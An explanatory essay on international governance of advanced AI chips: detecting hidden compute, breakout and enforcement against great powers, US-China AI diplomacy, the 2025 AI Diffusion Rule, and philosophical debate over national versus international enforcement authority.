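| 10^26 | 29,000 | 29 MW | Satellite images, unless the owner hides the cooling |
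| 10^27 | 290,000 | 290 MW | Satellite images and electricity records |

Data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but would need cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building that small. With 1,000 chips, the rooftop equipment could be mistaken for that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, a computer program detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in a sample of satellite images and missed every smaller one.

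Electricity records have a similar problem. Data centres use nearly the same amount of power day and night, which is unusual for commercial buildings, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors might visit all of the larger ones, but they would need very good intelligence to know which smaller ones to inspect.

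A low limit is therefore safer if everyone obeys it but easier to break in secret. Breaking the 10^24 limit that Scher and colleagues propose would take fewer than 300 chips, about a sixth of the number of H100s in the Operation Gatekeeper smuggling case. Their 16-chip rule addresses this, since 16 H100s would need five years to reach 10^24. But 19 groups of 16 could do it in 100 days if they could work together efficiently over the internet. Start-ups have already trained fairly small models on computers on several continents.

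Newer chips, or arithmetic at lower precision, would make the secret project even smaller. But an agreement can be worthwhile even if inspectors miss some small projects. Many existing models took more than 10^24 operations to train, so one secret run just above that limit might not produce anything new. Inspectors mainly need to catch projects large enough to change the balance between countries, and those are easier to find. The size needed to change that balance will keep shrinking, though, and nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous.

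A large secret project might still be possible. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the chips produced so far might remain untraced after a more thorough search. They don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

### Who would punish a great power?

The United States and China could each veto Security Council sanctions against themselves. An Executive Council with only those two members would have the same problem. Supporters can reply that states could punish an offender without the Security Council. An agency could publish its findings by majority vote, as the IAEA did with Iran, and supplier states could then stop selling chips to the offender.

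That threat would work well against most countries. It would work less well against China, which is building its own chip industry, and hardly at all against the United States, whose companies design most AI chips. If either country broke the limits, the main penalty would be that the other stopped complying too. The threat of mutual withdrawal also helped support the nuclear agreements of the 1970s, when Washington and Moscow monitored each other with satellites and other intelligence because the Soviet Union wouldn't accept inspectors. Such a threat can work without an international court or police force, but only if each country can detect cheating early enough to respond.

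A related worry is breakout, in which a country follows the rules until it is ready to abandon them. Suppose a monitored data centre has 100,000 H100s that may only run existing models. If the government expelled the inspectors and used all the chips for training, it could pass 10^24 operations in seven hours and 10^26 in about 29 days. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, which would be far too long here because the country could pass both thresholds before the notice period ended.

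Cutting power to the site would stop the chips only until the government restored the power. Keeping the chips in small groups with slow connections would give other countries more warning, because engineers would have to rewire the building. Hardware off-switches would be stronger, if they existed. However, one forbidden training run wouldn't necessarily produce a dangerous model, and another country could begin its own within days. The greatest danger would come from a country that had secretly improved its algorithms while others had not. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips.

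### Secrets and abuse of power

Data centres hold commercial secrets, personal information and sometimes military work. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets, and the treaty still has no inspectors. Belfield would limit visits to the largest data centres and have inspectors check randomly chosen racks for tampering, which wouldn't require seeing what the chips were calculating. This is a good solution once reliable monitoring devices exist. Until then, inspectors would have to see more, and Scher and colleagues accept that some sensitive information might leak.

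Whoever controlled the system could also use it for their own ends. Leading AI companies might press for standards that only they could afford to meet, and a government could use a chip register to watch its opponents. If the United States could switch off chips remotely, countries that import them would have good reason to fear American pressure. Proposed safeguards include requiring several governments to approve a shutdown and publishing the security processor's design so that anyone can check it for hidden controls. Ansari found no detailed plan for sharing control of an off-switch.

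Narrow rules would also help. Only about one in 400,000 chips is among the most advanced AI chips, so an agency could ignore nearly every computer. But a narrow list of chips wouldn't limit the power of an agency that also policed research. It would have to decide which ideas scientists could study, and a government could easily abuse that power. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan carries some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the present AI race carries more.

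### What Washington and Beijing have said

American and Chinese officials met for 12 hours in New York to prepare for a September 2026 summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a line for reporting AI incidents and shared procedures for threats such as uncontrollable AI agents, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. The US trade representative said export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the AI discussions, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*.

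Before meeting Xi Jinping on 24 September, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). A White House fact sheet then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports. On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

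Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Trump said they had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Trump didn't say what either would involve. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

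That military commitment appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports a broader account from China's state news agency, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how it would check compliance or which operations would count as major, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

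The two countries had been clearer in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, though the agreement included no inspections. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the point appeared in both a White House statement and an official Chinese summary.

Neither government has publicly offered to limit its own chips or training runs. The US Commerce Department tightened controls on Chinese access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and at the regional summit there Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The incident channel is still a practical step, because each government could use it to explain an accident before the other mistook it for an attack. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed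 to limit their nuclear missiles.

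## Does a government's duty to its own citizens justify national control?

Governments that want to keep national control of AI chips can argue that their first duty is to protect their own citizens. Philosophers call this a special duty, which we owe only to people in a particular relationship to us, such as our children or fellow citizens, as opposed to a general duty, which we owe to everybody. Most philosophers think governments have both kinds, but they disagree about where special duties come from and how far a government may put its citizens' interests ahead of foreigners'.

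The argument for national control also confuses whose interests an enforcer should weigh with who the enforcer should be. An American official could give a Malaysian's safety the same weight as an American's, and an international inspector could favour his own country. A government's duty to its citizens is a good reason to keep chips from people who would attack those citizens, but a weaker reason to ration chips among harmless buyers. That duty doesn't settle which level of government should enforce the controls.

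### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is a useful test because it restricted friendly countries as well as rivals. It required a US licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the destination. Mayer Brown (2025) divides the destinations into three groups, and AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the terms for each:

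- **Eighteen allies.** Companies based in places such as Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Taiwan could receive chips there without applying for a licence.
- **Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau.** Officials would presume denial for China, Russia and the rest of this group, and for their companies anywhere in the world.
- **Everyone else.** Officials would presume approval until the chips licensed for a country reached a total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million for 2025 to 2027. After that they would refuse.

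For the H100, the cap comes to

790,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips.

The capped group included India, Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Israel, Switzerland and Poland. Every country had the same cap, whatever its population. India, with about 1.45 billion people, could have had one H100 for every 29,000 people, while Malta could have had one for every 11.

The cap was less strict than it appears from these figures. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips didn't count towards it, which exempted the great majority of orders. A company that met American security standards could apply for up to 320,000 chips over two years. A government could double its country's cap by aligning its export controls and technology security with those of the United States. Approved companies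 from the United States and its closest allies could also put up to 7% of their AI chips in any one country outside the allied group. The cap therefore mainly restricted large local buyers that the US government hadn't approved.

The AI diffusion rule never took full effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security told its officials not to enforce the requirements due to start in May 2025 and said it would formally rescind the rule. Nobody can say how well it would have worked, but the Bureau did explain what the rule was meant to achieve.

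U.S. officials defended the 2025 AI diffusion rule by appealing to a duty to Americans and a duty to people elsewhere. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), they cited threats to American security, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and also promised that "humanity can reap these critical benefits" from AI. The preamble to the rule itself, the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), mentions better access to health care, education and food across the world.

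### Causing harm and withholding a benefit

Most people think it is worse to injure a stranger than to fail to help one. A government exposes people to harm if it lets chips go to a biological weapons laboratory, whereas it withholds a benefit if it refuses them to a hospital network in India. Supporters of a strict licensing policy can therefore defend it as a way to prevent harm, while critics attack it for hoarding something useful.

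The duty not to expose people to harm is owed to everyone, so it supports chip controls even if Americans get no priority. A Malaysian has as much interest as an American in stopping an AI-designed virus. But this argument justifies blocking only sales that carry a real risk, whereas once a country had reached its cap, officials would have refused further licences to careful buyers as well as careless ones.

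Defenders of the rule could answer that officials can't reliably tell dangerous buyers from safe ones, and that thieves or hostile customers might gain access to any large cluster. That is a reasonable argument for security standards, but it doesn't explain why 50,000 chips would be safe in Malta while 60,000 would be too dangerous in India.

Whether refusing an export licence counts as a harm depends on what one compares it with. When Washington refuses an Indian buyer a licence for AI chips, the buyer is worse off than if Washington had done nothing, because Nvidia would have sold it the chips, but no worse off than if nobody had invented them. The political philosopher Robert Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, made the same point about fair legal treatment for foreigners, which one can describe either as benefiting them or as not harming them.

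The second comparison is better, because the government is stopping a sale between two willing companies. The idea of withholding a gift fits especially badly when the chips are travelling from Taiwan to Malaysia. The refusal can still be right, just as it is right to stop a shop from selling a gun to a robber, but the government needs a reason for interfering and can't simply say that it owes foreigners no favours.

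### Special duties as a division of labour

Goodin took long-established law as a rough guide to shared moral beliefs and found that a government is often allowed to treat its citizens worse than foreigners, although people usually assume it must treat them better. A government may conscript its citizens but not foreigners. It may let a factory's fumes damage its citizens' property but may not let them drift across the border. American law limited the liability of nuclear plant operators to $560 million, but international law wouldn't have recognised that limit if a reactor in Detroit had polluted Canada.

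These examples are hard to reconcile with the idea that citizenship simply strengthens the duties we owe everyone. If it did, governments would have to take more care to avoid harming citizens than to avoid harming foreigners. Goodin also rejects the view that a country is like a club whose members accept burdens in return for benefits, while outsiders get neither. Such a club would admit foreign workers who contribute a great deal and expel severely disabled people who never could. Yet countries often deny these workers full membership, and hardly anyone thinks they should expel disabled people.

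Goodin argues instead that special duties are a way of sharing out general ones. If hundreds of people on a beach all swim out to save someone, they get in each other's way and more people may drown, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. Everyone still has a duty to see that swimmers are safe, but the lifeguard has the job of rescuing them. In the same way, each government looks after its own citizens because this is usually an efficient way to look after everyone.

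Dividing the work of protecting people among states gives each government a reason to concentrate on its own citizens, but only while that division of labour works. People whose own state can't or won't protect them become the responsibility of all states. Goodin thinks the present division works so badly that governments are often wrong to put their own citizens first.

David Miller, a defender of national ties, objected that Goodin's system puts poor countries in charge of poor people and rich countries in charge of rich ones. Goodin replied that this is a fault in the existing borders, which his model gives us grounds to correct.

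A more troubling objection for enforcement is that, if the only aim is to do the job well, a weak state might have to become the colony of a competent one. By the same reasoning, Washington could take over Malaysia's export controls whenever it thought it could run them better. Goodin answered that colonial rule would be justified only if the people had no strong interest in governing themselves and the colonial power really served them. The idea seems absurd because at least one of those conditions is usually false. This is a good reply, and it means that an efficient enforcer must also prove that it is acting for the people it controls.

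Goodin's model offers one unexpected defence of US chip controls. Goodin describes a lone bystander who must save a drowning swimmer because nobody else can. Similarly, if only the United States can keep chips from a dangerous buyer, it may have a duty to do so, even though nobody appointed it to police the world's chips. It would then be acting for everyone, and would have to give losses in Malaysia the same weight as losses at home.

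Goodin would probably also ask why foreigners should go without chips to make Americans safer. A Brazilian company denied chips under the rule would be in a similar position to a Canadian breathing Detroit's fumes. The US government could try to show that Brazilians gained enough safety to make up for the loss, or offer them something else in return, such as guaranteed access to computing power in American data centres.

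### What fellow citizens owe each other

Many people find Goodin's account too cold. Parents don't look after their own children because this is an efficient way to care for the world's children, and citizens may feel something similar about their country.

In *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, Miller (2005) argues that some groups are valuable in themselves and that special duties are part of what holds them together. A gang could fail to justify such duties because injustice is built into it. Miller thinks nations can justify them, since a shared identity gives meaning to people's lives and helps them sustain democracy and social justice.

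Miller lets a government favour its own citizens less when it might do harm than when it is deciding whom to help. It may never violate foreigners' basic rights, even for a large benefit to its citizens. When it provides resources or protects people from third parties, it may give its citizens' interests more weight. Its duty to foreigners is weakest when another government should have helped them but failed to, and social justice at home then generally comes first. He also expects countries to deal fairly with one another, but offers no simple rule for when this conflicts with justice at home.

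On Miller's view, the US government could supply American researchers before foreign ones if chips were scarce, but it couldn't contribute to a famine abroad to protect Nvidia's customers. Most refusals to sell chips abroad fall between these cases. They don't usually violate a basic right, so Miller would probably ask whether the terms were fair. An identical cap for India and Malta looks hard to defend as fair, while security standards that any company could meet look much easier to defend.

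Critics doubt that national ties justify this much. Veit Bader's *Reasonable impartiality and priority for compatriots* (2005) argues that the duty to fight poverty and gross global inequality limits what citizens may do for each other. In *A Liberal Defence of (Some) Duties to Compatriots*, Seth Lazar accepts that a valuable relationship can justify a duty if the relationship couldn't exist without it. Citizens of a liberal state treat one another justly through shared institutions, so they must protect and improve those institutions. But they can do so without favouring each other over foreigners in everything else.

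Miller replies that a morality without national loyalty wouldn't motivate people to make sacrifices. He may well be right about human psychology, but Goodin could agree and count this as another reason to give each nation responsibility for its own members. Lazar's narrower duty seems easier to defend. It would support controls that protect American elections or hospitals from cyberattack, but not controls whose only purpose was to win business for American companies.

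In *Boundaries and Allegiances* (2001), Samuel Scheffler looks for a middle way between two views of why we care for people close to us. As Abizadeh and Gilabert describe them in *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?* (2008), one view is that this care benefits humanity at large, and the other is that we think these people are worth more than others. Scheffler rejects both and says that valuing a friendship for its own sake involves accepting special responsibilities to the friend. These responsibilities give us strong reasons to act, but other moral considerations can outweigh them.

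Scheffler's distributive objection is that when members of a rich group favour each other, they add to the advantages they already have over poorer outsiders. The Diffusion Rule is open to this objection, since all 18 favoured allies were wealthy and most poorer countries faced a cap. Scheffler would presumably want the US government to show that the gain in security justified widening the gap between rich and poor countries.

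Abizadeh and Gilabert argue that equality and loyalty don't conflict at the level of principle. They say an abusive marriage creates no duty of loyalty, so relationships create such duties only under certain conditions, which come from people's equal worth. Scheffler could reply that loyalty within a healthy relationship can still conflict with helping a needier stranger. Abizadeh and Gilabert accept that duties can conflict in this way, so an official deciding on a licence application would face much the same choice on either account.

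National loyalty does not explain which countries were in the group of 18 that had no cap. Norwegians and Poles are equally foreign to an American official, and both countries belong to NATO, yet Poland had a cap and Norway did not. The difference had to rest on another reason, such as a lower risk of diversion in Norway, and evidence could show whether that reason was correct.

### Shared laws and shared protection

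Other philosophers, such as Thomas Nagel and Michael Blake, base special duties on the institutions that citizens share. Nagel and Blake write about economic inequality, so their arguments apply more directly to distributing chips than to preventing attacks.

*Distributive justice, state coercion, and autonomy* (Blake, 2001) starts from the idea that people should be able to run their own lives. A state limits that freedom by threatening to punish anyone who breaks its laws, so it must be able to justify those laws to everyone who has to obey them, including the poorest. Blake thinks the poorest could reasonably object to a system that left them worse off than they needed to be. People outside that state have a claim to relief from severe poverty, but not to a more equal share.

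In *The Problem of Global Justice*, Nagel (2005) argues that a state acts in its citizens' name. Citizens must obey its laws and are also, in a sense, their authors. Nagel thinks this gives citizens a claim against arbitrary inequality that foreigners lack, though foreigners can still expect humanitarian help. If he is right, the United States could keep many more chips per person than India without injustice, as long as it didn't ignore urgent needs there.

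*Obligations beyond national borders* (2008) objects that coercive institutions also exist internationally. The Diffusion Rule, for example, covered transfers within foreign countries, so one Malaysian company could have needed American permission to sell a server to another. Defenders of Blake can reply that foreign rules affect people only occasionally, while their own state's laws govern them constantly. That is true of most Malaysians but less so of a data-centre operator whose whole business depends on American chips. By extending its law to that operator, Washington took on at least some duty to justify the law to the operator.

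Nagel can avoid this conclusion, because the US government didn't claim to act in Malaysians' name. But it would be strange if a government could owe people less by giving them no say in the rules it imposes on them. Nagel could answer that such rules might be wrong for reasons unrelated to inequality.

Klosko (2009), in *Cosmopolitanism, Political Obligation, and the Welfare State*, finds a gap in both arguments. Even the poorest citizens have good reason to accept laws that keep them safe, so why must the state also reduce inequality to justify its power? Klosko's answer depends on public goods, benefits such as national defence that reach everyone in an area whether or not they contribute:

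1. People can't live decent lives without security and a few other public goods.
2. These goods need widespread cooperation, so the state makes almost everyone contribute.
3. Everyone who has to contribute should have an equal say in how the state provides them.
4. An equal say means little without some education, income and free time, so citizens must make sure that their fellow citizens have enough of each.

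One objection is that countries also produce public goods together. Klosko replies that most of these, such as a stable trading system, aren't essential to a decent life, and that people contribute to them only indirectly, through their governments. But he concedes that protection from climate change, disease, nuclear proliferation or terrorism could become an essential good that needs worldwide cooperation, though in 2009 he thought these threats weren't yet severe enough. He also says citizens owe these duties to each other as partners in a scheme of protection, so the duties could extend to foreigners if the scheme did.

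If chip controls protect the whole world from AI-assisted weapons, a Malaysian company that goes without chips is helping to produce a global public good, and Malaysians should have a say in the terms. If the controls protect only Americans, Malaysians are giving up chips for security they don't receive. The White House said it had spent ten months consulting allies, partners and others, but consultation is much less than the equal say that Klosko requires. The offer to double a country's cap let its government negotiate its own treatment but gave it no vote on the rule.

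### Choosing an enforcer

Someone who values people in all countries equally can still prefer national enforcement. National officials have courts, police and intelligence files, and often know local companies better than an international inspector would. By Goodin's reasoning, the best enforcer is whoever protects people most effectively, which may be a national government.

A government that cares only about its own citizens can also want a binding treaty. Suppose two rivals are deciding whether to build up AI chips without limit. Building gains a country 2 units of benefit and costs its rival 3 units of security. Each gains 2 by building, whatever the other does, so without an agreement both build and each ends up with

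2 − 3 = −1.

If both governments hold back, each has 0, so each does better for its own citizens under a treaty that binds them both, as long as it can detect cheating.

| | May prefer national enforcement if | May prefer a binding treaty if |
|---|---|---|
| The government counts everyone equally | National officials protect people best | National officials ignore harm to foreigners |
| The government favours its own citizens | It can protect them by acting alone | It needs its rivals to accept limits too |

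Nagel expects that effective international institutions will probably have to come first, and that people will then demand that they become fair and accountable, so his view does not simply support national control. An international agency with too little democratic control might therefore be a step towards a better one, though it could also fail to improve.

A universalist who trusts national officials takes a different risk, because those officials answer to voters at home, who notice a lost sale or an attack on their own country sooner than a shortage of chips in Brazil. Goodin would let us replace a lifeguard who proved incompetent, but would want bystanders to interfere only in clear and serious cases. No court or assembly has the authority to take chip enforcement away from the US government, though other countries can complain, refuse inspections or buy from someone else.

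### When everyone agrees on the facts

Better evidence could settle many arguments about the Diffusion Rule, such as whether a cap would have reduced smuggling. Others would remain. Suppose analysts agree that an extra 10,000 chips would bring Brazilians $50 million of benefits, with a 1% chance that someone diverts the chips and does $3 billion of damage to Americans. The expected damage is

0.01 × $3 billion = $30 million.

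Leaving Nvidia's profit aside, a government that counted everyone equally would approve the sale, because $50 million is more than $30 million. A government that gave Brazilian interests a weight of w, with American interests at 1, would refuse if

50w < 30, or w < 0.6.

Goodin's argument gives an official reason to choose a weight below 1 only where a rough rule that favours citizens works better for everyone in the long run. Miller would allow a lower weight if the official were deciding how to share a benefit, but not if refusing the licence violated Brazilians' basic rights. Two officials could therefore accept the same intelligence report and still disagree, because one thinks refusal harms Brazilians and the other thinks it only withholds a benefit.

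A universalist and someone who puts Americans first could also disagree about the purpose of the controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had a responsibility "to preserve and extend American AI leadership". A universalist might support that aim because they believed American developers were more careful than their rivals, but would have to reconsider if Chinese developers proved just as careful. Someone who wanted the United States to lead for Americans' own benefit would not.

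## When should enforcement power sit above the state?

Even a government that weighs foreigners' interests fairly can be the wrong body to control their chips, because they have no say in its decisions or because it can't enforce those decisions alone. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several tests for when power should move above the state. Their arguments make a good case for international inspection and a right of appeal, but a much weaker one for a single body that could cut anyone off from computing power.

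### Starting from the lowest level

Subsidiarity is the principle that a task should stay at the lowest level able to do it adequately. Follesdal (2025), in *Subsidiarity*, describes it as a presumption in favour of local authority, so anyone who wants to centralise a power has to show that a more central body would achieve the goal more effectively or efficiently.

Some chip controls clearly require more than one government to act. A Dutch ban on deep ultraviolet machines achieves little if Japan sells them, so the two governments need at least a joint policy. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a country with lax AI rules may gain an advantage over stricter ones, which gives every government a reason to loosen its own.

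By the same reasoning, other tasks should move to lower levels. A Malaysian customs officer can count servers in a Malaysian warehouse more cheaply than an inspector who flies in from Vienna. Companies could even do some of the work. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that data-centre operators already have billing records and basic data on how customers use their hardware. Operators could probably use these to tell whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing it has used.

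Heim and colleagues want operators to keep such records, check who their customers are and sometimes cut off those that break the rules. But they warn that many countries would need to adopt the scheme, since developers could otherwise move somewhere less strict. Operators would hold the records themselves, but governments would have to agree on what operators must record.

The European Union's version of subsidiarity is narrower. It applies only where the EU shares power with its member states, and it lets the EU act only if they can't achieve the aim well enough themselves and the EU could do it better. The principle covers the AI Act but not export licensing, where the EU's power is exclusive, so it can't explain why the EU enforces rules on the largest AI models while national governments still decide on export licences.

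Follesdal also separates theories of subsidiarity by what they protect. Some mainly shield the local authority from interference, even if it governs badly. Others put individual people first and let a higher authority step in when a local one fails them. The Confucian philosopher Mencius, for example, held that responsibility for people who couldn't support themselves fell first to their families, then to the community, and finally to the ruler, who had to keep granaries for those with nobody else to turn to. Follesdal finds the theories that put people first easier to justify, because the others ignore how a local authority treats people inside or outside its borders.

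Indonesia, for example, has no dedicated export control system. If its independence comes first, other governments should not intervene. But if people's safety matters more, those governments have grounds to step in and, as in Mencius's account, a duty to help, perhaps by paying for Indonesian inspectors.

The right level of enforcement also depends on the goal of the controls, which subsidiarity doesn't determine. A body that covers every country has an obvious advantage if chip controls exist to stop AI-assisted attacks anywhere, but an agency that included China could hardly enforce controls meant to keep the United States ahead of China. It can also be unclear which authority is the most local. The legal theorist Da Silva notes that the authority closest to a problem may not be the one whose people it affects most. For example, Malaysia is the authority closest to a data centre on its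 territory, but a cyberattack launched from there might do its damage in Ohio.

### Spreading sovereignty across several levels

Pogge (1992), in *Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty*, rejects the assumption that one level of government must dominate. He proposes moving power from the state both up to regions and the world and down to provinces and towns, so that people govern themselves at every level and feel some loyalty to each. He expects this to improve the prospects for peace, reduce severe poverty and oppression, strengthen global democracy and slow environmental damage.

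Pogge would keep a decision local where possible, because people nearby usually understand it best and outsiders' votes would dilute their control over their own lives. He would move it to a higher level when it seriously affects people elsewhere who would have no say in a local decision. On this view, a Malaysian town should decide whether a data centre may use its water. But it shouldn't decide alone whether the operator may rent unlimited computing power to someone developing cyberweapons, because most of the victims would live elsewhere.

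Enforcement becomes difficult when two levels of government disagree. If a world body allowed a shipment and the US government forbade it, someone would need the authority to make the final decision and enough power to enforce it. Ulaş (2016), in *Doing things by halves*, argues that some compromises between separate states and a world state are less feasible than the world state their supporters reject.

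The European Union is the best counterexample, because its members generally obey its court even though it has no army. But Ulaş points out that each member can leave whenever it chooses, and he takes this to mean that each is still sovereign. A chip regime built the same way would bind the United States only as long as the United States wanted to stay.

### Who deserves a say?

Pogge's reason for centralising depends on whom a decision affects. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, restates a more demanding principle he defended in 2007. He would give a vote to everyone whom any possible decision, on any possible agenda, would probably affect. He counts possible decisions because the people affected depend on which option wins, and that depends on who votes, so the vote's result can't be the basis for deciding who gets to vote.

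Goodin accepts that this brings in almost everyone on earth, and concludes that ideally everybody would vote on everything. He argues that people with nothing at stake would do no harm, because they would vote at random and not change the outcome. He admits that the strength of existing states may make such a democracy impossible, and that it might even be undesirable while people have so little empathy for strangers.

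*Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (Abizadeh, 2008) relies on a narrower principle, that a democracy must justify coercion to everyone it coerces. Abizadeh applies this to immigration, arguing that foreigners should share control over a state's border policy because the state uses force and threats against them at its borders. He argues that people bound by a coercive rule must be able to take part in making it, because coercion puts one person under another's will even if it leaves plenty of other options. Officials can't meet this requirement just by thinking of reasons that foreigners ought to accept.

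Take a Malaysian operator that owns 1,000 H100s and wants to rent them all to a Chinese developer. American rules forbid this without a licence, under threat of penalties and the loss of future supplies. The two principles cover different people:

| | Does the rule affect them? | Does it coerce them? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Yes | Yes |
| A Malaysian hospital that rents from the operator | Yes, if the lost business raises prices | No |
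| The Chinese developer | Yes | Partly; the rule mainly binds its suppliers |
| A Brazilian who might suffer an AI-assisted attack | Yes | No |

Goodin's principle fits the purpose of the controls, because it counts the people they are meant to protect. But it would give the operator one vote among billions. The political philosophers Angell and Huseby consider whether people with more at stake should have more votes. Suppose the rule costs the operator's owners $20 million, while the rental would expose 10 million people to an expected loss of $1 each. The owners would have almost no influence if everyone had an equal vote, but twice as much influence as everyone else combined if votes were proportional to stakes. Neither way of allocating votes seems sensible for deciding a question of security.

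The political theorists Fung and Gray define the principle more loosely, as a right to influence decisions that affect us. This version allows for hearings and written objections as well as votes.

Abizadeh's principle gives the operator a much stronger claim but leaves out the Brazilian. The principle also depends on what counts as coercion. David Miller has replied that preventing people from doing one thing isn't coercion if they have enough other options. Refusing to let the operator buy chips looks like prevention, but telling it which customers it may serve for as long as it keeps the chips looks more like coercion.

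*Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* would grant the right to a say only to people who are involuntarily and indefinitely subject to a state's coercion. The operator's claim is fairly strong even under this stricter test. It chose to buy chips that came with American rules, but nearly every advanced chip comes with them, so a company in this business has little choice. The rules also have no end date.

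Giving the operator a say wouldn't require a world government. Abizadeh notes that Ontario and Manitoba have a border but decide who may cross it through shared federal institutions. The United States and Malaysia could similarly keep separate licensing offices and agree on rules for chips in Malaysia.

### Hearing outsiders without giving them a vote

The international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti takes a middle position in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013). He thinks states are now more like flats in one crowded building than separate mansions. Each government keeps its power but holds it partly on trust for everyone else. It should listen to the foreigners its decisions affect, weigh their interests and explain itself. It may still put its citizens first, but it shouldn't harm foreigners when another policy would serve its citizens just as well.

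BIS fell short of this standard with its November rule on chip exports and remote access. It issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect without the usual prior public comment, and it hasn't publicly explained why it singled out each of the five countries. A trustee would also have looked for less burdensome options, such as accepting monthly reports from a Malaysian operator's suppliers instead of requiring a licence, as BIS does for American companies. If such reports wouldn't make a Malaysian operator safe enough, BIS should explain why.

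Trade law offers an encouraging precedent. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled against the way the United States applied a ban on shrimp from countries that didn't protect sea turtles. It accepted the ban's aim but objected, among other things, that those countries got no formal hearing, written reasons or appeal. The United States improved its procedures, kept the ban, and won in 2001 when Malaysia challenged it again. Exporting countries got a fairer process but couldn't veto the ban. In a dispute over chips, though, the United States would probably invoke the national security exception in trade rules.

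A government can also hold a hearing and then ignore it, so Benvenisti's duties are much stronger if a court or international body can check its reasons. Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, gives some grounds for thinking modest steps are worthwhile. National democracies began by limiting rulers' arbitrary power and making them accountable, long before most people could vote.

### When would an international agency be legitimate?

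Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane propose a standard for international bodies in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They consider global elections unrealistic for now, but don't think that the consent of governments is enough, since many governments don't represent their people. They set three main conditions:

- Minimal moral acceptability: the body must not persist in violating the most basic human rights.
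- Comparative benefit: it must provide something that people couldn't get without it, and shouldn't do much worse than a feasible alternative.
- Institutional integrity: its conduct must broadly match its stated goals and procedures.

They also want democratic states to keep consenting to the body, and outsiders to have enough information to challenge it.

An international chip agency would be morally unacceptable if it knowingly helped governments use its register to track dissidents. Its supporters might find it easier to show that the agency would avoid this than to show that it would improve on national enforcement. It would add little if it only repeated the checks that Malaysian customs officers already make, but it would be useful if it could verify a limit that bound both the United States and China, which neither country's regulators could do alone.

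Integrity is a problem for national controls too, as the US government's decision to take a fee on H200 sales to China suggests. An international agency would have the same problem if it were strict with Malaysia but excused its most powerful members.

Buchanan and Keohane give special weight to the consent of democracies, so China's refusal to join wouldn't by itself make the agency illegitimate, though it could leave the agency with too little to offer. The agency also might not need to give every member a veto. In *Collective Self-Determination and International Authority in Climate Governance*, the political theorist Stilz suggests that global environmental institutions may have to stop relying on consensus and penalize states that don't comply. Justifying the same approach for chips would require showing that the danger is comparably serious.

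### The danger of a single authority

Immanuel Kant feared that a world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism". In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a universal state would crush freedom and then collapse into anarchy. Pogge (1997) explains in *Europa y una federación global* that Kant also saw that a federation of sovereign states couldn't make peace truly secure. Pogge thinks Kant might have preferred to divide power between several levels of government if he hadn't wrongly believed that sovereignty was indivisible.

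Control over AI chips could give a despot a kind of power that Kant did not foresee. Suppose an agency could switch off any advanced chip in the world, and hospitals, banks, newspapers and armies all depended on AI. Whoever controlled the agency could threaten all of them at once without sending soldiers. They could also stop their opponents from building the AI systems needed to resist, which might make their rule permanent.

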